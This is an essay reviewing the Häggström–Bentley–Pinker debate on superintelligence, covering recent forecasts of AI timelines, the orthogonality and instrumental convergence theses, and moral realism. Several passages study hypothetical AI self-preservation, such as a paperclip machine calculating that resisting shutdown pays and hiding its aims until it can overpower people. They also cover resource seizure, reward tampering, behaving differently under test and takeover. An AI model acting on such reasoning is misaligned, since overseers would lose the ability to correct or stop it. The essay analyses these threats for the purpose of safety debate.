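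Bentley's essay is an attempt to explain this certainty with three "laws", which he describes as a simplified summary of decades of research.

His law about challenge is that intelligence develops only to overcome pressing difficulties. Most organisms have never needed a brain, and very few have needed a complex one. A program that reads number plates for the police will never become cleverer by modifying itself, because reading number plates doesn't require it. To build a general intelligence, people would have to set their AI ever harder and more varied problems and reward it for solving them. He concludes that AI will become only as intelligent as we make it, and that none will run out of control.

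His law about structure is that a bigger brain or computer is not enough. Seeing, moving and remembering need different arrangements of neurons. Likewise, each new kind of problem needs a new algorithm, which somebody has to invent and add without damaging the existing ones.

Bentley's law about testing is that each small change to an intelligence may destroy abilities it already has, so engineers must test it completely every time. The amount of testing can grow exponentially as the intelligence increases. He thinks this cancels out the exponential growth in computer speed, and compares it to how accelerating gets harder as one approaches the speed of light.

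Häggström's main reply is that the human brain already runs software that can solve an open-ended range of problems. Such algorithms therefore exist, and Bentley would have to know that nobody will find another in the next century, or over whatever period is considered. Häggström calls such certainty dogmatic faith. Bentley could answer that the brain is a large collection of specialised algorithms rather than a single one, and he writes something close to this. But superintelligence would then require many inventions, which would make it slow to build but still possible.

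Bentley also argued from experience that progress takes hard work, that each algorithm solves one problem, and that early gains tail off, as he and other developers had always found. In October 2017 Häggström replied, citing Yudkowsky, that developers would probably be able to make the same complaint five years before AGI, or even one year before. If so, we can learn little from it about how far away AGI is. This is a good reply to Bentley's certainty, but the complaint is still some evidence that AGI is distant, since developers would be at least somewhat more likely to make it if AGI were a century away.

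### No free lunch

To support his law about structure, Bentley cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. Suppose a program is looking for good solutions by trying one possibility after another, never the same one twice. Let *f* be a problem, *m* the number of tries, *d* the list of results the program gets, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ any two methods of searching. The theorem is that

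Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible problem *f*. In words, if all conceivable problems are equally likely, then every method does equally well on average, including blind guessing.

A simple example has three boxes, each of which either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A program may open two boxes. One program always opens the left box and then the middle one. A more sophisticated program opens the middle box first, then goes left if it found a prize and right if it didn't. Each program finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. The more sophisticated program does no better because the contents of one box provide no information about the others.

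Now suppose the left box is always empty, which leaves four arrangements. The simple program finds a prize in two of them and the sophisticated one in three, so a single regularity in the world has made the sophisticated program better.

Häggström had written a paper about the theorem a decade earlier, because the creationist William Dembski had used it to argue against evolution. In his blog post of March 2018, Häggström calls the result "an utter triviality" about a world with no structure. But in our world, objects persist, nearby things tend to resemble each other, and what worked yesterday often works today. A program that learns to exploit such regularities can do well on a vast range of real problems, though it will do worse on problems from a chaotic world.

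The theorem would be irrelevant even without this reply, because a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not every specialised program at its speciality. People use calculators, and a general machine could likewise write or borrow a specialised program whenever it needed one.

Bentley makes a similar mistake with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. He concludes from it that no algorithm can debug every other algorithm perfectly, so an AI that modifies itself could never be certain, without testing, that the new version worked in all cases. This is true, but human programmers have the same limitation and still improve their programs. An AI would only need to be right more often than wrong and to keep a copy of the old version.

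### A hundred features

Bentley illustrates the burden of testing with a program that sorts objects into two classes. If colour is the only feature the program uses, and there are ten colours, there are ten kinds of object. Adding a second feature with ten values makes 100 kinds, and 100 such features make 10¹⁰⁰. He then asks the reader to imagine the program driving a car, with "road" and "obstacle" as the two classes.

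Bentley's arithmetic is correct. A computer that checked a trillion cases every second would need about 3 × 10⁸⁰ years to get through them all, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. But the same argument would also rule out software that already exists. Bentley insists that "partial testing is not sufficient", and Häggström replies that no engineering project ever gets more than partial testing. He asks Bentley to calculate how many cases the developers of Microsoft Word would have had to try to test it completely.

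Engineers can estimate how often a program fails without trying every case. If it makes no mistakes on three million cases drawn at random, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a million cases. The same calculation holds whether there are a billion possible cases or 10¹⁰⁰. But the estimate is reliable only if the test cases resemble the ones the program will handle in use. A self-driving car may encounter weather that nobody thought to include in the tests, and a sufficiently intelligent machine may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

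Bentley therefore has a point about trust, but he draws the wrong conclusion. If people can never fully test a very intelligent machine, they cannot be sure it is safe, but someone could still build one, particularly in a race like the one Armstrong and his colleagues modelled. Bentley quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such a machine on a large scale without a lot of testing. Minsky was describing what sensible people would do, but the law about testing would keep us safe from superintelligence only if everyone waited for the tests.

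Häggström's review is often rude, but several of his shorter points are fair. Bentley claims to speak for the people who build AI, yet leading researchers such as Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan took the danger seriously. The respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues, which Bentley cites as an example of hype, were also machine-learning researchers. Häggström also doubts that building AI makes someone an authority on its future, just as farmers have no special authority on the future of agriculture. Bentley writes that "we are terrible at predicting the future", recalling that in 1961 the computing pioneer Claude Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Shannon's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Bentley's own forecast of "never".

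### What later models have overtaken

Bentley wrote in 2018 that no AI could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, run a robot along a busy street, wash dishes and plan an investment strategy. He said this followed from his law about structure. A single general-purpose network can now transcribe speech, write software, play games and draft investment plans, and developers use closely related networks to steer cars and robots. Physical work such as washing dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen is still much harder for machines, but the claim that each new problem needs a new algorithm has proved wrong.

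Much of what Bentley wrote about size has also held up poorly. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, it stressed that the methods were the same as for GPT-2. The improvement came from making everything bigger. Häggström's 2018 response has partly held up poorly too. He accused Bentley of attacking a straw man, saying that no serious thinker believed computing power alone would produce superintelligence. By July 2021 he was asking whether the crucial ingredient might lie in "brute-force expansion" of language models, and pointing out that nobody knew where the ceiling was.

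The predicted slowdown from testing has not appeared. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. If testing slowed progress as predicted, each doubling of the time horizon should take longer than the last. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still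 growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Bentley's law about challenge has held up best. Developers improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, setting them problems and rewarding success, much as he described. Models have improved most where people could supply plenty of challenges. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has worked well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

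But it doesn't follow that people will always control how far this goes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so nobody had to devise harder problems for it. AI can also write problems for other AI. The law explains how intelligence grows, but it doesn't explain why growth must stop at a level people choose, as Bentley needed it to.

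### Does a dangerous machine need common sense?

Sceptics often argue that AGI must be far off because AI still makes ridiculous mistakes. In his July 2021 post, Häggström discusses an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball during a football match but followed a linesman's bald head instead. People conclude from such stories that machines lack common sense and that worries about them taking over the world are premature.

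Häggström answers that people tend to use "common sense" to mean whatever AI still does worse than they do. Since AGI by definition matches people at everything, there will be something that people do better until it arrives, and someone will call that common sense. The existence of such failures therefore cannot show that AGI is distant. I think their number and seriousness might still be evidence of how distant it is, since a machine that fails at one odd task is probably closer to AGI than one that fails at a thousand.

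He then makes a more important argument, that the concept of AGI is misleading because it implies that a machine must acquire every human ability before it can start improving itself and become dangerous. AI was already better than people at some things and worse at others. The football match is no better evidence that machines lack common sense than chess is that people lack it. The more ​​useful question is which abilities a machine would need to take power from humans. He suggests that designing better AI is probably one, and using language another, because people control the world largely by talking and writing.

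Häggström questions whether a machine needs common sense to outperform people. He gives the example of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze to marked positions. Human players soon notice that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Researchers had built a program that solved these puzzles better than people but had apparently never learned this. Häggström writes that nobody had given a clear argument for why the same could not happen with a bigger task, such as taking over the world.

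The Sokoban example shows less than he wants it to. The game has a few fixed rules, and the program can retry without limit. Anyone attempting to seize power would face opponents who adapt, and a single stupid mistake might reveal the attempt. A machine that lacked common sense might do a great deal of damage and still fail to take over. He argues more convincingly that nothing guarantees a machine will learn to wash dishes before it learns to design other machines.

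In their expert survey, Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be better than people at *every* task, but if Häggström is right, a machine could be decisive well before then. Their respondents did not expect this. Their median estimates put the automation of AI research 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. That is later than their estimate for machines that do everything better, which is another contradiction. Häggström welcomed signs that researchers were moving towards other concepts, such as "prepotent AI", meaning AI that humans could not stop and that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has.

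### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have since moved in the direction he wanted, and now mostly ask when AI will be able to do AI research. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) for the nonprofit AI Futures Project. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts then moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

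Three months later they abruptly changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would rather use on its own than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

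Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

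If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress can compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that simply extrapolating such compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. As a simplified example, suppose that doubling the speed of research takes 12 months, and that each further doubling needs the same amount of work. The next doubling takes 6 months, the one after that 3, and so on, so all the later doublings together take only another 12 months. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the one before, because the easy discoveries have already been made, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, and progress in speeding up research gradually stalls. The dividing line in this example is twice as much work, at which every doubling takes 12 months.

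Häggström wrote in his 2018 essay that self-improvement may or may not be fast enough to be called an "intelligence explosion". That depends on whether the returns on reinvested intelligence grow or shrink, which he did not claim to know. Experts at the time did not expect an explosion. In both surveys, they gave a median chance of 10% that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of human-level AI.

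The November forecasts are not independent, because Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same METR estimate for one company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Lifland and colleagues were also badly surprised by METR's figures, which they take to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They concluded that the model had been wrong, but offered only tentative reasons why. Their simpler methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept the existing model and counted only the runs that matched METR's estimate,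 the median was February 2027.

The timing depends heavily on judgement, the ability to tell which research is worth doing. Forecasters who give the February date usually assume that by September 2026 AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher. METR's tests of public models later in November give some reason to doubt this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Anthropic has stronger models than the public ones METR tested, and the public ones are also improving at hard-to-score tasks. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to be very good at this kind of work, so a forecaster who expects judgement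 to lag behind programming can accept METR's doubling times and still put the date well after 2027.

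## Why would a superintelligent machine endanger people?

Pinker saw no reason why a superintelligence would harm anyone, so he did not need to deny that one was possible. Häggström replied with a theory about what very intelligent machines would try to do. If the theory is right, a machine could destroy humanity even if it did not hate us and nobody had built it for a harmful purpose.

### Losing control

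In Bentley and colleagues, Häggström compares humanity's position after the arrival of superintelligence with that of chimpanzees today, whose fate depends mostly on human decisions and very little on their own. He thinks confining the machine would work only briefly at best. Once we had lost control, our fate would depend on what the machine chose to do, and therefore on its goals.

The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because people will build the first superintelligent machine and can try to choose its goals, whereas chimpanzees had no say in what humans would be like. Pinker also doubted that a machine could take control. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he objects that without human cooperation a power-hungry machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", since it would need people to build its processors, supply its electricity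 and connect it to robots.

This is a fair objection to stories in which a machine seizes power overnight, but people may also hand over control gradually, for ordinary reasons. Häggström (2025) gave the example of chess in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a talk in Lund. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which human players could consult a program before each move. At first a person with a program could beat a program alone, but by the late 2010s the best strategy was to play whatever the computer recommended, and people lost interest. Häggström also cited a study in which doctors who used an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did by itself. If the same thing happens throughout business and government, organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't, and people will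 willingly supply Pinker's machine with its electricity and robots.

### The paperclip story

Häggström's main illustration comes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. An advanced AI runs a paperclip factory, and its programmers have given it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. They keep improving it until, more or less by accident, they make it good enough at designing AI to improve itself. It quickly becomes superintelligent. Its goal has not changed, so it turns the whole planet, including us, into paperclips, and then starts on the rest of the universe.

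Häggström says the story is deliberately cartoonish, and that as far as he knows nobody is afraid of actual paperclips. He uses it to show that a catastrophe does not require a mad scientist or a malicious machine. The factory's owners wanted something harmless, but the machine caused a disaster because it pursued that one goal with enormous ability and gave no weight to anything else.

The story assumes that something so intelligent could keep such a silly goal, and that a machine built to make paperclips would resist people who tried to stop it. A sceptic should question both assumptions. Häggström defends them with what he calls the Omohundro-Bostrom theory, after Bostrom and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He considers the theory plausible enough for people to take its predictions seriously, but not as certain as a mathematical theorem.

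### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

The first part of the theory is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine pursues a goal in this sense if it picks the actions it calculates will do most to bring about a certain result, which need not involve any feeling or desire.

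Häggström argues that a superintelligent machine could have the goal of maximising paperclips, because he defines intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a given goal, whatever the goal may be. Newcomers often object that the goal is too stupid for such a machine. Häggström replies that this confuses intelligence with goals. Making paperclips seems stupid to us because it conflicts with what we want. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program will use the same ability to play as badly as it can.

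Häggström says "almost any" because some goals refer to the machine's own intelligence. His example is a machine whose goal is to keep its general intelligence below that of an average dog in 2017. If the machine were superintelligent, the obvious way to meet this goal would be to make itself stupid. He regards such exceptions as contrived.

The thesis implies that a superintelligent machine could have harmful goals, so we cannot rely on its intelligence to make its goals good. It does not imply that harmful goals are likely, since developers will not choose a machine's goals at random. Someone could accept the thesis completely and still expect every superintelligent machine to be kind, because its makers wanted it to be.

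### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only as a means to its final goal. The second part of the theory, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that machines with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same instrumental goals. Häggström lists five:

- survival, which includes not letting anyone switch the machine off;
- getting more hardware and other resources;
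- improving its own software and hardware;
- preserving its final goal;
- if its final goal conflicts with human values, keeping a low profile until it can easily overcome human resistance.

Suppose the paperclip machine has made 5 million paperclips and could make another million a day for 1,000 days. Its owners decide to switch it off tonight. If it lets them, there will be 5 million paperclips. If it resists and succeeds, there will be 1,005 million. If it resists and fails, the angry owners will melt down the existing stock and there will be none. With only a 1% chance of success, resisting yields about 10 million paperclips on average, twice as many as giving in. The machine does better by resisting whenever its chance of success is above about 0.5%.

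Nobody gave this machine a survival instinct, and the calculation would be the same if it were making stamps or vaccines. If its owners were going to replace it with a machine that made 2 million paperclips a day, it would serve its goal better by letting them switch it off. The calculation also depends on the goal having no limit. A machine that only had to make a million paperclips by this evening would gain nothing from running tomorrow. But Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that such a machine could never be completely certain it had made a million, and might use ever more resources to check.

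The danger to people is most obvious when it comes to resources, because we live among materials, land and energy that a machine could use. Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, repeats Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People could also get in the machine's way, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that killing all humans might be the most efficient way to prevent their opposition, just as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than keeping him in prison. The machine would prefer imprisoning people to killing them only if it already shared some of our values.

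### Would it not change its mind?

Someone might hope that the machine would eventually see how pointless paperclips are and take up something better, such as protecting ecosystems. Häggström asks what "better" would mean to the machine while it was making up its mind. It has not yet changed its goal, so it would compare the two options by the number of paperclips each would produce. With invented figures, the choice looks like this:

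| Choice | Paperclips | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1 billion | 0 |
| Switch to protecting ecosystems | 10,000 | 2 million |

The paperclip machine bases its decision on the figures in the middle column, so it keeps its goal. It may know how many hectares of forest it could save, but the figures in the last column would make it switch only if it cared about forests.

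The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow view. As Häggström (2021) recalls in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he replied that if the machine switched goals, it had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

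Still, a machine's present goal can sometimes lead it to adopt a different one. In Häggström's example, a stronger machine that wants to protect ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and can read its program. It threatens to smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the captive complies, the stronger machine promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip machine compares 10¹⁷ paperclips with none and rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that this may not work on a machine that follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed approach under which an agent may refuse to give in to blackmail so that others have less reason to try it.

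Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, describes a more general version of this exception. A machine that has to bargain with others may benefit from a goal that makes its promises and threats believable, if the others can at least partly see that goal. In a very competitive environment, machines might all end up with nearly the same goal. This conflicts with a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, since a machine's intelligence would then influence its goal. But the three researchers did not find this reassuring, because a goal that helps a machine get its way with other machines may not be good for people.

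### Why alignment has to come first

If a superintelligent machine would protect its goal, people would have to get that goal right before the machine became superintelligent, because they could not correct it afterwards. This is why Häggström thinks alignment must come first. The usual method of building something, watching it fail and repairing it may not work.

In his STOA essay, Häggström takes from Yudkowsky the idea that human values are fragile, meaning that a small mistake in specifying them could lead to catastrophe once a superintelligent machine acts on them. *Extinction Risks from AI* gives the example of a machine that has to maximise the number of smiling humans and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling people because that raises its score further. Or the machine might alter its own program so that its measure of success is always at the maximum. That could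 also be dangerous, because the machine would then have a reason to make sure that nobody ever interfered with it.

A machine programmed with most of our values can still produce a worthless life if one is left out. Suppose a good life needs health, company and freedom, and we measure how good it is by multiplying the three together. A machine has 30 units of effort to divide between them. If it is programmed to value all three, it does best by putting 10 into each, for a score of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If its programmers forgot freedom, it will put 15 into health, 15 into company and nothing into freedom, because effort spent on freedom would not raise the score it was given to maximize. The true score, which includes freedom, is then 15 × 15 × 0 = 0.

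If we added the three values instead of multiplying them, the score would be 30 either way, and the mistake would do no harm. So the claim that values are fragile depends on whether a lot of one good thing can make up for a total lack of another. For many human values it probably can't. The claim also depends on how hard the machine optimises. An ordinary program with the same mistake would neglect freedom a little, and somebody would notice.

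Häggström argued in 2018 for starting work on alignment early even if superintelligence was decades away, because solving alignment might well take all or nearly all of that time. By the 2025 talk, he thought that people should take seriously the possibility that they had only years, and that nobody had a convincing plan.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is more confident about the plan. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, he argues that unfriendly superintelligence is among the unsolved problems we can rationally expect to solve, and that we should not let fear of a very improbable disaster delay the benefits of AI. But Häggström worries about timing as well as difficulty, since a solution that arrives five years after the machine would be too late. Although we have solved many problems that once looked hopeless, nothing in that record suggests that solutions arrive in time. Agar's expectation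 also depends on people doing the work, which they are less likely to do if they are told not to worry.

### "Don't build such stupid systems"

In Brussels, Pinker asked why anyone would give a machine a harmful goal or program it to survive at all costs. His advice was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström was annoyed, because he had explained minutes earlier why a machine might try to survive even if nobody had programmed it to. Häggström acknowledges that Pinker's advice could be a summary of alignment research, but it gives the impression that the work is easy.

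Pinker also argued, most fully in the 2019 essay, that intelligence does not bring with it an urge to dominate: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human reasoning comes with a desire to defeat rivals and accumulate resources because humans evolved by natural selection, which is a competition. An engineer who designs an intelligent machine has no reason to include such desires.

This sentence is close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker and Häggström agree that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, and both would reject the idea that an intelligent machine must become a tyrant because intelligent primates did. They disagree about instrumental goals. Pinker treats accumulating resources as a peculiarity of primates. In Häggström's theory, resources are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so a machine with no primate ancestors could work out that it should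 accumulate them.

At the workshop, Pinker said the dangerous machines in these scenarios were typically male, and suggested that they could just as well be compassionate and motherly. Häggström replied that this was barely more relevant than asking whether the next planet astronomers discover will be male or female. A month earlier, Häggström had answered a related argument from the science writer Michael Shermer, who thought a machine without emotions could not be aggressive enough to wipe us out. Häggström gave the example of a heat-seeking missile, which steers towards its target without feeling any aggression.

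Bentley compared future AI to cats and dogs, which people have bred to suit their needs and which are not plotting to kill us. He expected AI to adapt to us just as closely. Breeding worked because people stayed in charge for thousands of years and could get rid of animals that bit them. It is therefore a good model for developing AI weaker than us, but less helpful for a machine that can prevent its owners from replacing it.

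Pinker also calls the paperclip story "self-refuting" in his essay, and this is his best argument against it. The story depends on humans being clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. It also depends on the machine being able to work out how to rewire brains while making elementary mistakes about what people meant. Pinker thinks intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to interpret what a speaker intends.

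A superintelligent machine would certainly know that the factory's owners did not want to become paperclips, but it could carry on anyway. Similarly, people know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because it leads to children, but they don't feel obliged to reproduce, and they use contraception. Häggström makes the same distinction in his 2026 essay, where he writes that knowing human values is entirely different from endorsing them.

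Testing is a stronger reason for hope. Pinker observes that advanced societies have reduced deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% since the early twentieth century, and asks why engineers would suddenly stop being careful. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote in 2017 that worrying about killer AI was like worrying in the nineteenth century that cars would destroy humanity because nobody had yet invented brakes. Häggström replied that if nobody had managed to make brakes, people would have stopped buying cars. A car cannot copy or improve itself, so its failures stay small enough to learn from. Pinker's statistics are good evidence that people will make ordinary AI safer, but the gains they measure came from learning from mistakes, which Tegmark considered a terrible strategy for dangers that could end the world.

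### The dispute over "Enlightenment Now"

Pinker repeated his case in the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, which came out a few months after the workshop. Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk who then wrote as Phil Torres, published a long rebuttal of the chapter in 2018 and a shorter essay in January 2019. Häggström, a friend and co-author of Torres, recommended both on his blog. He accused Pinker of systematically misleading readers.

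The clearest example was Stuart Russell. Pinker had listed him among AI experts who were "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatened an existential catastrophe, but Russell had been warning about that danger for years. In his published response to Torres, Pinker defended the description by quoting Russell's remark that "there are reasons for optimism". According to Häggström, the remark introduces a list of ways to prevent the catastrophe, in an answer that takes the danger seriously throughout. Häggström is clearly right, because proposing ways to prevent a catastrophe does not mean doubting that it could happen.

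Häggström thought Pinker made this mistake because he misunderstood Häggström's field, existential risk. Pinker assumed that its researchers were announcing that we are doomed, so when he found one who saw a way out, he took that researcher for a sceptic. Most researchers in the field say that there are risks and that we need to find ways to avoid them.

Pinker answered the paperclip example by saying that nobody would ever build a machine with that one goal, precisely because of the havoc it might cause. Häggström replied that giving a machine goals close enough to ours is difficult and can go wrong in subtle ways. He mostly pointed to the literature, so anyone who read only this exchange would have seen little evidence of the difficulty. Pinker is probably right that no sensible company would deliberately build a machine with one crude goal and unlimited power, but his answer does not cover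 a company that tries to give its machine good goals and fails without noticing.

### Häggström's doubts about the theory

Häggström has also criticised the theory himself. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), which he finished in the year of the STOA collection, he examined four lines of criticism. He concluded that they are "far from conclusive" but give good reason for caution about the theory's predictions. He wanted further work to put the theory on firmer foundations. Until then, it was the only framework available for predicting what a superintelligent machine would do, which is a reason to use it but doesn't show that it is true.

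Self-referential goals like the one about the dog are the first of his four challenges. They raise the question of how large the class of exceptions is. The thesis is a claim about "almost any goal", but nobody has said precisely how to count goals.

Tegmark raises another challenge. People describe goals in terms of how they currently understand the world, and a machine that understands the world better may find that its goal no longer makes sense. He imagines a machine that has to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages kindness and churchgoing. Then it learns enough about the brain to conclude that souls do not exist, and its program does not determine what it should do next. The same could happen with more ordinary goals, since "human" and "wellbeing" are not terms of physics either. If so, a machine may have no stable final goal to preserve. This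 undermines the theory's predictions, but it also means that good goals given to a machine may not last.

The third difficulty is that human beings, the most intelligent agents we know, fit the theory badly. We are often unsure what we want, pursue goals that conflict, and change them under the influence of friends, books and advertising. An interview outline, *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), lists incoherent goals and the blurred line between final and instrumental goals among the theory's problems. For example, someone may start earning money to be free and end up wanting money for its own sake.

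An earlier critique, *AI prediction case study 5*, used humans to test Omohundro's predictions. Omohundro supported his view by pointing out that some people try to improve their abilities. But people who reject high-powered careers or give up some of their mental ability for other pleasures should count as evidence against it. The theory therefore requires either that superintelligent machines would differ from many humans, or that a typical human who became superintelligent would develop the drives he predicted. Neither possibility is absurd. Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine able to improve itself would be driven to clarify its goals and act more like the rational agents of economics. But nobody has built such a machine, and humans have made little progress in clarifying their own goals, despite having had a long time to do so.

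### Could a machine discover morality?

The remaining challenge to the orthogonality thesis is moral realism, which Häggström considers the main threat to it. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If they are correct, a superintelligent machine might discover that killing everyone is wrong, just as it might discover a new law of physics, and abandon any plan to do so.

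In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which covers everything humans can think about, including ethics. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. In their view, a machine with only instrumental intelligence might turn us into paperclips, but one with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and would see that it shouldn't do this.

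Müller and Cannon imagined a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. According to the theory they questioned, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They asked why it would never also work out that killing all humans is bad, and thought it arbitrary to assume that it could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

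Häggström answered that the machine could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, but whether it would believe this depends on what "bad" means. Greater intelligence helps a machine reject false statements as well as find true ones, so a smarter machine would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "increases suffering" or "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree that killing everyone is bad and see no reason to care.

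He argued that morality could save us only if three controversial claims were true: an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn what it is, and any agent that knew it would act on it. He called this the Moral Realism Tall Order. The last claim is the hardest to believe, since many people seem to know they are doing wrong and do it anyway.

Häggström noticed that his own defence was partly circular. His reply to Lindenfors assumed that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed goal of maximising paperclips, which is impossible if the tall order is true. He concluded that we should give the tall order some probability between zero and one. If there is a 20% chance that it is true, and its truth would remove the danger completely, a 10% risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. He considered about 10% a reasonable estimate of the risk over the next hundred years.

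Even meeting this tall order might not remove the danger. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it would try to rearrange all matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be that form, so the machine would kill us because morality required it. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested letting the machine convert almost the whole accessible universe while we keep the Milky Way.

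Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the model of a race between developers, suggested to Häggström that one could picture a machine's goal moving over time through the space of all possible goals. The goal can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and always ends up at the same point if the tall order is right. One possibility in between is that there are a limited number of resting points, some good for us and some terrible. Alignment would then mean starting the machine close enough to a good one.

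### How many goals are dangerous?

The instrumental convergence thesis is about tendencies, so philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make it precise, usually by counting goals. Suppose a machine can be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we pick at random which of the ten outcomes it likes best, it will prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten. Researchers have proved much more general theorems of this kind.

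Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. Even the simple example has a difficulty, because developers do not pick goals at random. If they train a machine to accept being switched off, they may get the one case in ten where it does. The example also shows only that the machine prefers to keep its options open. Counting goals does not show that such a machine would wipe out humanity.

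In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test the items on Bostrom's list. He found that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rationality makes some kinds of choice more likely than others. Agents tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom and Häggström expected. They also tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance and choices that give them more options later. Gallow did not find a similar tendency towards the other items, such as surviving and acquiring resources. He concluded that the results at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

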